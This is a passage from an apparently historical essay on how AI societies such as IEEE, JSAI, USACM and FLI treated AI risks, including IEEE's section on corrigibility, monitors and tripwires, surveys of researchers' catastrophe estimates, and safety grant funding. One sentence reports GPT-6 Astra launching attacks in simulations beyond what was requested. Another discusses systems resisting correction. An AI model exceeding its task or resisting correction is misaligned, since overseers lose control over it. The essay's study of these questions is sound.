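USACM did not define discrimination, and different measures of it can conflict. The bank's model accepts the same share of future defaulters in both groups, so it is fair by that measure. If the bank relaxed the rule on credit history for group B alone, it would refuse fewer reliable people in that group but probably accept a larger share of the group's defaulters. USACM also favoured public scrutiny of training data but allowed institutions to restrict access to protect privacy or trade secrets. A bank could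 use the trade secrets exception to reveal very little.

The other bodies had similar concerns. JSAI warned its members that AI might create new inequality and discrimination. Stone and colleagues thought police software that predicts where crimes will happen could either reduce human prejudice or subject innocent people to unjustified surveillance. They wanted governments to remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy, and to hire people who understand AI. They opposed regulating AI as a whole because the risks differ so much from one use to another. One of IEEE's committees noted that bias in data or algorithms could disadvantage members of certain groups. By 2017 discrimination was a standard subject for such bodies, and the January 2015 list of three risks was most clearly untypical in omitting it.

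### Superintelligence outside IEEE

Neither the letter on weapons nor the USACM statement mentions superintelligence. The omission from the letter was probably deliberate. FLI existed largely because of the danger from advanced AI, and Hawking, Musk and Tallinn were among the signatories. Russell was due to speak at the same conference on "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that", so he was happy to discuss both dangers in one talk. Researchers who considered the danger from advanced AI absurd could still sign a letter about weapons alone.

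In a brief discussion, Stone and colleagues dismissed the worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, saying that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. They also doubted that a race of superhuman robots was possible, a stronger claim than the 2009 panel had made.

The report's terms of reference partly explain this. According to Complexity Digest's *2016 Report* (2016), the standing committee asked about "a typical North American city by the year 2030". The authors chose eight areas of life, including transport, healthcare, education and entertainment, and left out warfare because it was beyond their expertise. Although a study of city life over fourteen years can conclude that a threat is not imminent, the questions about loss of control in Horvitz's memo were outside its scope. The authors' main long-term concern was economic. Stanford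 News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* opens with their view that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the fruits of an AI-dominated economy.

Their reassurance has only partly held up. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations went beyond what anyone had requested, but it made them while working on a task that people had set, which is still some way from having lasting goals of its own.

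JSAI's guidelines do not discuss superintelligence, but two of the nine articles deal with control. In the fifth, members accept responsibility for keeping AI under control. The ninth is much stranger because it applies to AI itself, which must follow the same guidelines as JSAI's members if it is to become a member, or something like a member, of society. JSAI was evidently willing to imagine machines that could understand ethical rules and choose whether to obey them. It did not explain how to make them obey. This is the control problem, which is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers still acts as they intend.

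### IEEE's section on superintelligence

The first version of IEEE's report has a seven-page section on the control problem, titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that performs at least as well as a person across many kinds of task. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of FLI co-chaired the section's six-member committee. The other members were Selman, Roman Yampolskiy, Carrick Flynn of FHI, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

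The committee thought that future systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed". It argued that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. It accepted Bostrom's argument about shared sub-goals, except for systems whose objective explicitly discourages them, and wanted systems to be corrigible in the sense Soares and colleagues had proposed. AAAI's leaders had treated this theory as remote, but a much larger society had now published it under its own name.

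The committee also argued that engineers may find it hard to add safety to a capable system after they have built it. Its example was C, a programming language from the 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero character instead of storing the text's length at the start. This saves memory, but a program that copies text until it reaches the zero can run past the space reserved for the copy. If that space holds 8 characters and a user types 200, the rest overwrite neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take over the program. By the time programmers understood how serious this was, an enormous amount of software depended on C, and in 2016 these attacks were still among the most common and damaging.

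The C example supports the advice to think about safety early. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's larger fear, because programmers have always been able to repair affected programs one at a time. Dietterich and Horvitz expected people to deal with AI's failures in much the same way. The committee also needed the premise that a capable system might resist repair, which it based on the argument about self-preservation.

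The committee gave monitoring a smaller role than AAAI's leaders had. It recommended monitors, tripwires and closed test environments, but only as a backup. It wanted systems to be "safe by design", meaning that these precautions would be unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system would fail this standard if it had strong reasons to manipulate its operators and was prevented only by limits on what it could do. OpenAI's barriers and rapid halt orders in 2026 would also count as a backup. The standard is sensible, but the committee had no method for meeting it, and engineers who can't yet build a safe design have to rely on the backup.

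Much of the remaining advice concerned the people who build AI. The committee recommended that:

- organisations set up review boards of impartial experts for their most ambitious projects, with a special review if a system greatly exceeds expectations, improves itself rapidly or resists correction;
- researchers share their work on safety freely, but weigh the risks before they publish other results;
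- employees be able to tell the wider research community, without fear of retribution, that their laboratory is neglecting safety;
- developers accept Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be for the benefit of all humanity.

The committee also asked for designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is hard to reconcile with corrigibility. If operators can shut down and modify a system as they like, bad operators can modify it for bad purposes. A system that refuses them may also refuse good operators who want to correct a mistake. The weapons letter warned about obedient machines in the wrong hands, while MIRI worried that machines would not obey their operators. The committee saw both dangers but did not explain how one design could avoid them.

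By the second version, IEEE's initiative had grown to 250 members and received over 200 pages of comments. The same co-chairs ran the committee, but its title now referred to "Alleged" artificial general intelligence. In the executive summary, IEEE attributed to "some theories" the claim that advanced systems would be increasingly dangerous and difficult to correct. It added that probably not every design for such a system could be aligned with human interests. The wording suggests that some participants disliked the subject, but the summary also uses "alleged" when referring to machines' capacity for autonomy, so the word may partly reflect general editorial caution.

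The initiative planned to have its committees vote on the recommendations for a final version in 2019, but even the final version would not be an official IEEE position. Formal standards require approval through IEEE's procedures, and the first three projects the initiative inspired dealt with ethical concerns in system design, transparency and data privacy. So IEEE gave the existential-risk organisations a platform, which AAAI's leaders had not done in their statement, but it did not adopt the organisations' conclusions.

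### The five documents compared

The order in the table runs from the strongest formal backing to the weakest.

| Document | Writers and authority | Main risks | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSAI, 2017 | Ethics committee; the society's board approved it | Misuse, discrimination, loss of privacy, unsafe systems | Not discussed, but AI itself must follow the guidelines |
| USACM, January 2017 | ACM's US policy council; its European counterpart also approved it | Biased decisions that nobody can explain or challenge | Not mentioned |
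| IEEE, 2016 and 2017 | Volunteer committees; drafts for comment, not IEEE policy | Violations of human rights, bias, misuse of personal data, weapons, unemployment | A full section on the danger and how to reduce it |
| Stone and colleagues, September 2016 | Seventeen authors whom a Stanford-hosted study appointed; no society voted | Unfairness, loss of privacy, lost jobs, unequal wealth | Not an imminent threat |
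| Future of Life Institute, July 2015 | Individual signatories; announced at IJCAI, but no society adopted it | An arms race in autonomous weapons | Not mentioned |

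## What did AI researchers at large believe?

Dietterich and Horvitz had called the risk of losing control of AI "very small and far in the future". Most of their fellow researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off. But when survey teams asked how likely human-level AI was to turn out extremely badly for humanity, the median answer was usually about 5%, and few people would call a 5% chance of something like extinction very small. The teams mostly surveyed people who had published at the big AI conferences. AAAI did not publish a survey of its own members until 2025, when 475 took part.

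### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom's evidence about expert opinion came from a survey that he and Vincent Müller, another philosopher at FHI, carried out between November 2012 and May 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 549 people by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine would one day exist, and to divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

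| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
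| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The dates are medians, so half of each group gave an earlier year and half a later one. The percentages for outcomes are averages. Across the whole sample, the median respondent was 90% confident of human-level AI by 2075 and gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

Müller and Bostrom reported a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but this figure depends heavily on who replied. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and many of these people were committed to building general intelligence. The other 55 replies came from two groups much closer to the membership of a research society. Their average was lower but still substantial, at about 20% for any bad outcome and 7% for an extremely bad one.

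People who found the subject silly may also have ignored the invitation, particularly after reading that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer, but only three did. Two of the three expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average and median, but three people are too few to show whether non-respondents differed in general.

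Computer scientists had disagreed about the risks of AI for decades. Müller and Bostrom report that in 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and the United States. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

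Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and was one of the 17 people who wrote the hundred-year study's first report, doubted that Bostrom's respondents represented the field. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

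Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, named Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them, so this was an eminent group. They could choose between four answers:

| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
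| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline that said the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he added the 54 fellows in the third row to the 20 in the fourth and counted 92.5% of respondents against Bostrom. That total groups someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 with someone who thought it impossible.

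Stuart Russell, one of the 54, objected in a reply written with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the institute, but the note about him under the reply leaves this out. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat to humanity, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited researchers in the earlier survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, though with 29 replies that may have been only 15 people. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

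They also noted that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. He thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. Other people who worried about AI held similar views. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on the danger wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did. They wanted to begin the research at once because they thought the research would take several decades.

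### Why a date doesn't measure concern

Whether to worry about superintelligence depends on how likely it is ever to arrive, how likely it is to go badly if it does, and how long preparing for it would take. Etzioni's question addressed only the first, and only for people who answered "never".

Suppose one researcher expects superintelligence in 15 years and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, while another expects it in 60 years and sees a one-in-five chance. On Etzioni's reading, only the second researcher doesn't consider AI a threat. If it would take 50 years to learn to control a superintelligence, the second researcher would want to start work within a decade.

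The most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey generally thought that superintelligence was decades away and that it carried serious risk. Their median estimates were an even chance of human-level AI by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that, so most of them would presumably have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. On average, they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21%.

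The poll does support the narrower conclusion that a quarter of the fellows who replied didn't fear superintelligence, because they thought nobody would ever build it. That is a substantial minority of distinguished researchers, and larger than Bostrom's readers might have guessed. The poll doesn't show how many of the other 60 were worried.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought his article had contributed useful data, but he didn't answer the objection that he had never asked about risk.

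### The 2016 survey of conference authors

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) ran a better test in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* surveyed everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading meetings on machine learning. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Most of the team worked at FHI or at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and FHI and FLI helped pay for the survey. The team took more care over who replied than Müller and Bostrom had. The invitation did not mention the subject, and respondents were paid, which should have attracted some people with no strong opinion.

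Their stricter definition of human-level AI required machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was an even chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition when he surveyed 200 authors from an AAAI and an IJCAI conference in early 2017, and found the same date. His respondents are probably the closest match to the societies' members, but he didn't ask them about catastrophe.

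The typical AI researcher was optimistic but took the possibility of disaster seriously. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chances of different long-run outcomes for humanity. The median estimates were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction.

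The team also showed respondents part of an argument by Russell, that a highly advanced machine will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. This is the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem in its most extreme form. The answers are the best evidence available on whether AAAI's leaders represented the field:

- 70% thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and 11% thought the problem wasn't real.
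- 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it more valuable.
- 50% gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%.

Dietterich and Horvitz had taken much the same position in October 2015, so on priorities they seem to have been fairly typical.

When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research on minimising the risks of AI, 48% of respondents wanted more than at present and 12% wanted less. The definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing risk, so someone who worried only about buggy driverless cars could have answered "more". The result is therefore only limited support for the existential-risk organisations.

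The researchers' forecast dates deserve less trust than their opinions. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every human occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two events should be nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the change of wording moved the combined forecast from 45 years to 122.

### The later surveys

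Two members of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, ran a similar survey with new colleagues in autumn 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences, and 524 replied. They defined human-level AI as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, the lowest in the series.

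To find out whether individuals had changed their minds, they also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them. This group's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could easily be random.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported two further survey rounds, in 2022 and October 2023. The 2023 round added authors from four more venues, including the AAAI and IJCAI conferences. Their opinions were similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, which makes the earlier surveys a more reasonable guide to the views of AAAI's members.

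| Survey | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 (20%) | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% |

Estimates varied widely around the median. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, either because thinking about the risks made them more worried or because people who were already worried had thought about them more.

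Opinion on safety research changed much more than opinion on the odds. The share of respondents who wanted it given higher priority rose from 49% in 2016, by the team's later count, to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. From 2016 to 2023, the share who considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% to 54%, but respondents still didn't think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

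In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly, giving each person one of three versions of the question. One asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got this version. A second version asked only about cases where this happened because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Those cases can't be more probable than the broader outcome that includes them, yet 51% of the people who saw this version gave at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the broader question.

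The gap is small and may be partly chance, but it suggests that "5%" is a rough way of saying "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". Another team had found a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the team asked, with much lower estimates from those who had first seen the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

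### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) rejected the whole approach of asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They objected that it treats researchers as though they could see the future and leaves no room for concerns researchers would raise themselves. They also pointed out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the surveys. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

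Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 4,260 usable responses, but a smaller share of the people invited took part than in any of the surveys by Grace's team. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. The usable responses came from about 4% of those invited.

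Their result is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can believe that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more about the fake videos already in circulation. Grace's respondents also ranked the nearer dangers first when given a list of eleven. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups with powerful tools, authoritarian control and inequality came next, and a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh.

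By either method, researchers worried most about people using AI to do harm. On this point, the letter on autonomous weapons and the Japanese society's guidelines were closer than the January 2015 list to what researchers at large later said.

### The forecasts against AI in 2026

Enough time has passed to check a few of these surveys' forecasts. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students, in about 2050, and to prove theorems fit for the top journals in about 2059. The second milestone also required machines to choose the theorems themselves, which is harder to judge. But, as 许 reported, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and AI companies solved hundreds of mathematical problems in a short time. Putnam questions, which have known solutions, are much easier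 than these problems.

The 2023 respondents did little better on this point, although they had seen ChatGPT. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. More recent panels have also been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one edition of the test soon after the survey closed.

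Researchers were too optimistic about robots. In 2016 they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but this had not happened by 2023. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks between 2016 and later survey rounds, and the expected date had become later for 15 of them. As of late 2026, no machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, so the forecasts for human-level AI remain unresolved.

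All 80 fellows in Etzioni's survey correctly predicted that superintelligence wouldn't arrive by March 2026. But 74 of them also expected it to arrive after March 2041 or never, and that prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did, at least in mathematics.

We can learn little about the median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from respondents' mistakes about dates, because they gave that estimate on the assumption that human-level AI would exist, whenever it came. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer, which might have made researchers more afraid because people would have less time to prepare, but the median stayed at 5% and the average fell from 14% to 9%.

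## Who paid for the research, and which agendas followed?

Dietterich and Horvitz ended their October 2015 article by asking fellow researchers, industry and government funding agencies to give more attention to software quality, cybersecurity and the ways people and computers work together. They mentioned no sum of money or particular programme. Three months earlier, FLI had picked 37 research teams, including one led by Dietterich, to share about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk.

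AAAI contributed no money to these grants. When FLI announced them, Dietterich welcomed them on AAAI's behalf in a statement to Etopia News (2015). He noted that many of the winners were AAAI members and encouraged other organisations and funding agencies to join in. A research society could offer mainly an audience and some respectability. Communications of the ACM, for example, passed FLI's call for proposals on to its readers.

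### Musk's $10 million

Dietterich and Horvitz published their list of three risks too late to have prompted Musk's gift or shaped FLI's call for proposals. FLI released its open letter on 12 January 2015, and Musk promised $10 million three days later. FLI issued its call on 22 January, according to Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*. The list came out on 26 January.

The researchers who signed the open letter gave Musk a group of respected scientists who wanted to do the work. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in FLI's announcement, which Robohub reposted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The letter probably didn't change his mind about the danger, since he was already worried about AI. Tallinn had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, as CSER (2015) reported, and most of Musk's money was to go to technical research.

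In the press release that Stauth wrote for Oregon State University that March, Dietterich called the attention to AI's risks "long-overdue" and the funding a very important step. He also said that the idea of machines becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate people was more science fiction than fact. He thought cyberattacks would be a good focus for some of the first work.

Dietterich made these remarks, which played down the most dramatic risk, while FLI was considering his grant application. The deadline for initial proposals had been 1 March. He still got the grant, so FLI evidently did not require applicants to believe in a threat of extinction.

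### The competition

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) restricted grants to research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. It gave priority to work that would still help if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time. Applicants could do this by studying advanced AI directly, or by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution.

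This compromise let a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away propose a project on driverless cars and add a paragraph about why it might matter later. But nobody can tell from such a proposal how much the applicant cared about the project's long-term relevance.

FLI also wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone. It warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for funding from companies, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university computer science, or DARPA, the US military's research agency. Dietterich and Horvitz later appealed to these kinds of funder. In principle, the two appeals were complementary, with FLI paying for the speculative work and the established funders paying for the rest.

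The first round was deliberately easy to enter. Applicants for a research project sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV, and they didn't need earlier publications on the subject. Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts assessed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the winners received around 7% of the money all applicants had requested.

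### Why Open Philanthropy added money

FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift in this first round. The rest of the $7 million, $1,186,000, came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created to look for promising causes. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the staff contributed because they thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. They also saw the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and worried that academics with strong proposals might lose interest in the subject if FLI turned them down.

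Another, more mundane reason was that Musk had required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project drew only on the first year's $2 million, so FLI could not have spent the whole sum if it had funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money covered the shortfalls, and its staff helped several applicants spread their budgets over three years.

Open Philanthropy also had a say in which proposals won grants. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy's staff believed these four would have failed in the first round without him. They also estimated that about eight of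 the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered its money, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by reducing other grants.

These estimates are unusually good evidence of causation because they come from people who watched the decisions and tried to work out what would have happened otherwise. But they are a funder's assessment of its own grant, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

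Funders and researchers were closely connected. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants were or had been associated with FHI, that MIRI's former director now worked at GiveWell, and that another applicant was both a friend of several staff and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell still thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers.

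Some mainstream academics may have withdrawn by choice. After the first round, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions then withdrew strong proposals. GiveWell suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason they withdrew, and that this helped explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because the AI systems that people now worry about most are based on deep learning.

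### Near-term robustness and long-term control

The largest grant was $1.5 million, 21% of the total, for a centre on AI policy directed by Bostrom, according to Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER, so two existential-risk organisations shared the money. Four conference and education grants came to $449,000, or 6%, although FLI had expected to spend roughly 15% on education. That left about $5 million for 32 research projects, an average of just under $160,000 each. These were recommended amounts, and FLI later put the total it had awarded at $6.5 million.

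FLI did not label the projects as near-term or long-term. Its summaries show how widely they ranged:

| Lead researcher | Project | Closest concern |
|---|---|---|
| Stefano Ermon | Reasoning methods that guarantee how wrong an answer can be | Software errors |
| Thomas Dietterich | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously | Software errors |
| Owain Evans | Learning what people want from choices that are often irrational | Sorcerer's Apprentice problem |
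| Paul Christiano | Systems that act as a human operator would have acted if consulted | Sorcerer's Apprentice problem and loss of control |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Simple models of systems that don't resist correction | Loss of control |
| Seth Baum | Estimating how people might build superintelligence, and what would make it safer | Existential risk |
| Heather Roff | Keeping AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control | Weapons that work as intended |

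The projects in the middle of the table are the hardest to assign to one side. Evans started from programs that infer what people want from their choices. These programs usually assume that people choose perfectly, so if someone puts off a tax return every year and pays a fine, the program might conclude that they enjoy paying fines. Evans wanted to allow for procrastination and impulse. This would improve a digital assistant, and Dietterich and Horvitz's advice to work out what people intend depends on it. Evans also asked whether a machine could learn the whole of human values in this way, which is a question about the control problem.

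By early 2017 FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Such counts can overstate the grants' effect, since a productive researcher would have published something anyway. Open Philanthropy tried to allow for this. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Another eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these people were fairly likely to have done similar work without the money.

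It also became more worried that researchers could relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it, though it named no examples. Such relabeling would make the influence of either framing hard to measure, because a grant proposal that only relabels old work can look the same as one with a new agenda.

### Dietterich's own project

Dietterich received $200,000, somewhat more than the average. On the day of the announcement, he complained to Etopia News about press coverage that treated growing intelligence as the main reason people might lose control of a machine. Some FLI projects would explore such cases, he said, but an ordinary bug can also make a program uncontrollable. Today someone can usually stop such a program by pressing control-C or rebooting. He added that computers may become harder to stop when something goes wrong as engineers make them more secure against attackers.

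That last point deserves more attention than it got. A shutdown command lets someone outside a program override it, which is also what an attacker wants to do. Protection against cyberattacks can therefore make loss of control worse, even if the machine has no goal of surviving.

Dietterich's project dealt with unknown unknowns, such as a medical system's first encounter with a new disease. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that his team took programs that sort objects into known categories and tested them on objects from unfamiliar ones. With more training data, one kind of program became more confident that the new objects belonged to the known categories. The team saw a similar effect when a neural network trained on ordinary photographs had to classify images from a computer game. More data made the programs better at their normal task, but not at indicating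 when they couldn't classify an object.

The obvious solution is to score each object for strangeness and sound an alarm above some threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because nobody has examples of everything a system might meet. Dietterich's team found a way to set it using a large sample of unlabelled objects and an estimate of how many of them are unfamiliar.

In an invented example, a car company records 10,000 objects on the road and estimates that 10% are of kinds its system has never learned. The engineers try a threshold that 20% of familiar objects exceed, so about 1,800 of the 9,000 familiar objects should exceed it. If 2,790 objects do, the other 990 must be unfamiliar. The engineers can therefore calculate that the threshold catches 99% of the 1,000 unfamiliar objects without looking at any of them.

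But the car also reacts to one familiar object in five, so it won't get far if its safe response is to pull over. The guarantee can also fail if the estimated share of unfamiliar objects is too low, while an estimate that is too high keeps the guarantee but causes more false alarms. In this example, if only 5% of objects were unfamiliar, engineers who still believed the figure was 10% would have to lower the threshold until about 98% of familiar objects set off the alarm.

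The method also depends on the sample resembling what the car will meet later. It can cover strange objects already on the roads, but it isn't guaranteed to cover those that first appear next year. It is of little use against the machine that Bostrom and MIRI had in mind, which fully understands its situation but has the wrong goal.

### The presidential address

Dietterich gave his presidential address to AAAI in Phoenix in February 2016. In the published version, Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI was not yet robust enough for the high-stakes jobs people were starting to give it. He said such systems needed to withstand five things:

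1. mistakes by their human operators;
2. badly specified goals, such as an order to get to the airport as soon as possible;
3. cyberattacks;
4. errors in their models of the world;
5. aspects of the world that their models leave out.

The second and third come directly from the January 2015 list, and the first is close to the risk of shared autonomy that he and Horvitz had added in October. The last two are a more careful version of software errors. A program without bugs can still fail because its model of the world is wrong or incomplete.

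Dietterich spent most of the address on these last two, and described eight ideas that researchers were already pursuing. Four are for uncertainties that a system can represent. In one of them, the system judges a plan by its average result in the worst cases instead of its average result overall. For example, a driverless car might have a choice of two routes. The motorway takes 30 minutes on 95 days out of 100 and 130 minutes on the other five, which averages 35 minutes. The back road always takes 38. A car that minimises its average time takes the motorway. But the motorway averages 80 minutes on the worst 10% of days, so a car that considers only those days takes the back road.

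This helps only if the car's model includes the five bad days. If the model leaves out the motorway bridge's occasional closures, the motorway comes out better in both calculations. Dietterich therefore offered four more ideas for dealing with what a model omits: detecting when the model no longer fits, learning causes instead of correlations, running several different methods in case one fails, and continually adding knowledge. He explained that no model can be complete, because a more complex model needs more training data to be equally accurate, and a model of everything would need an impossible amount.

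Dietterich also made an argument that could have appeared in a paper by an existential-risk organisation. Engineers usually tell a system what to maximise and let it find the best solution. That solution often lies at the extreme edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. A more powerful optimiser should be better at finding such edges. Russell's warning about machines that give people exactly what they ask for rests on much the same idea. Dietterich drew an engineering lesson from it and suggested that researchers learn from organisms, which survive with inaccurate models and plenty of redundancy.

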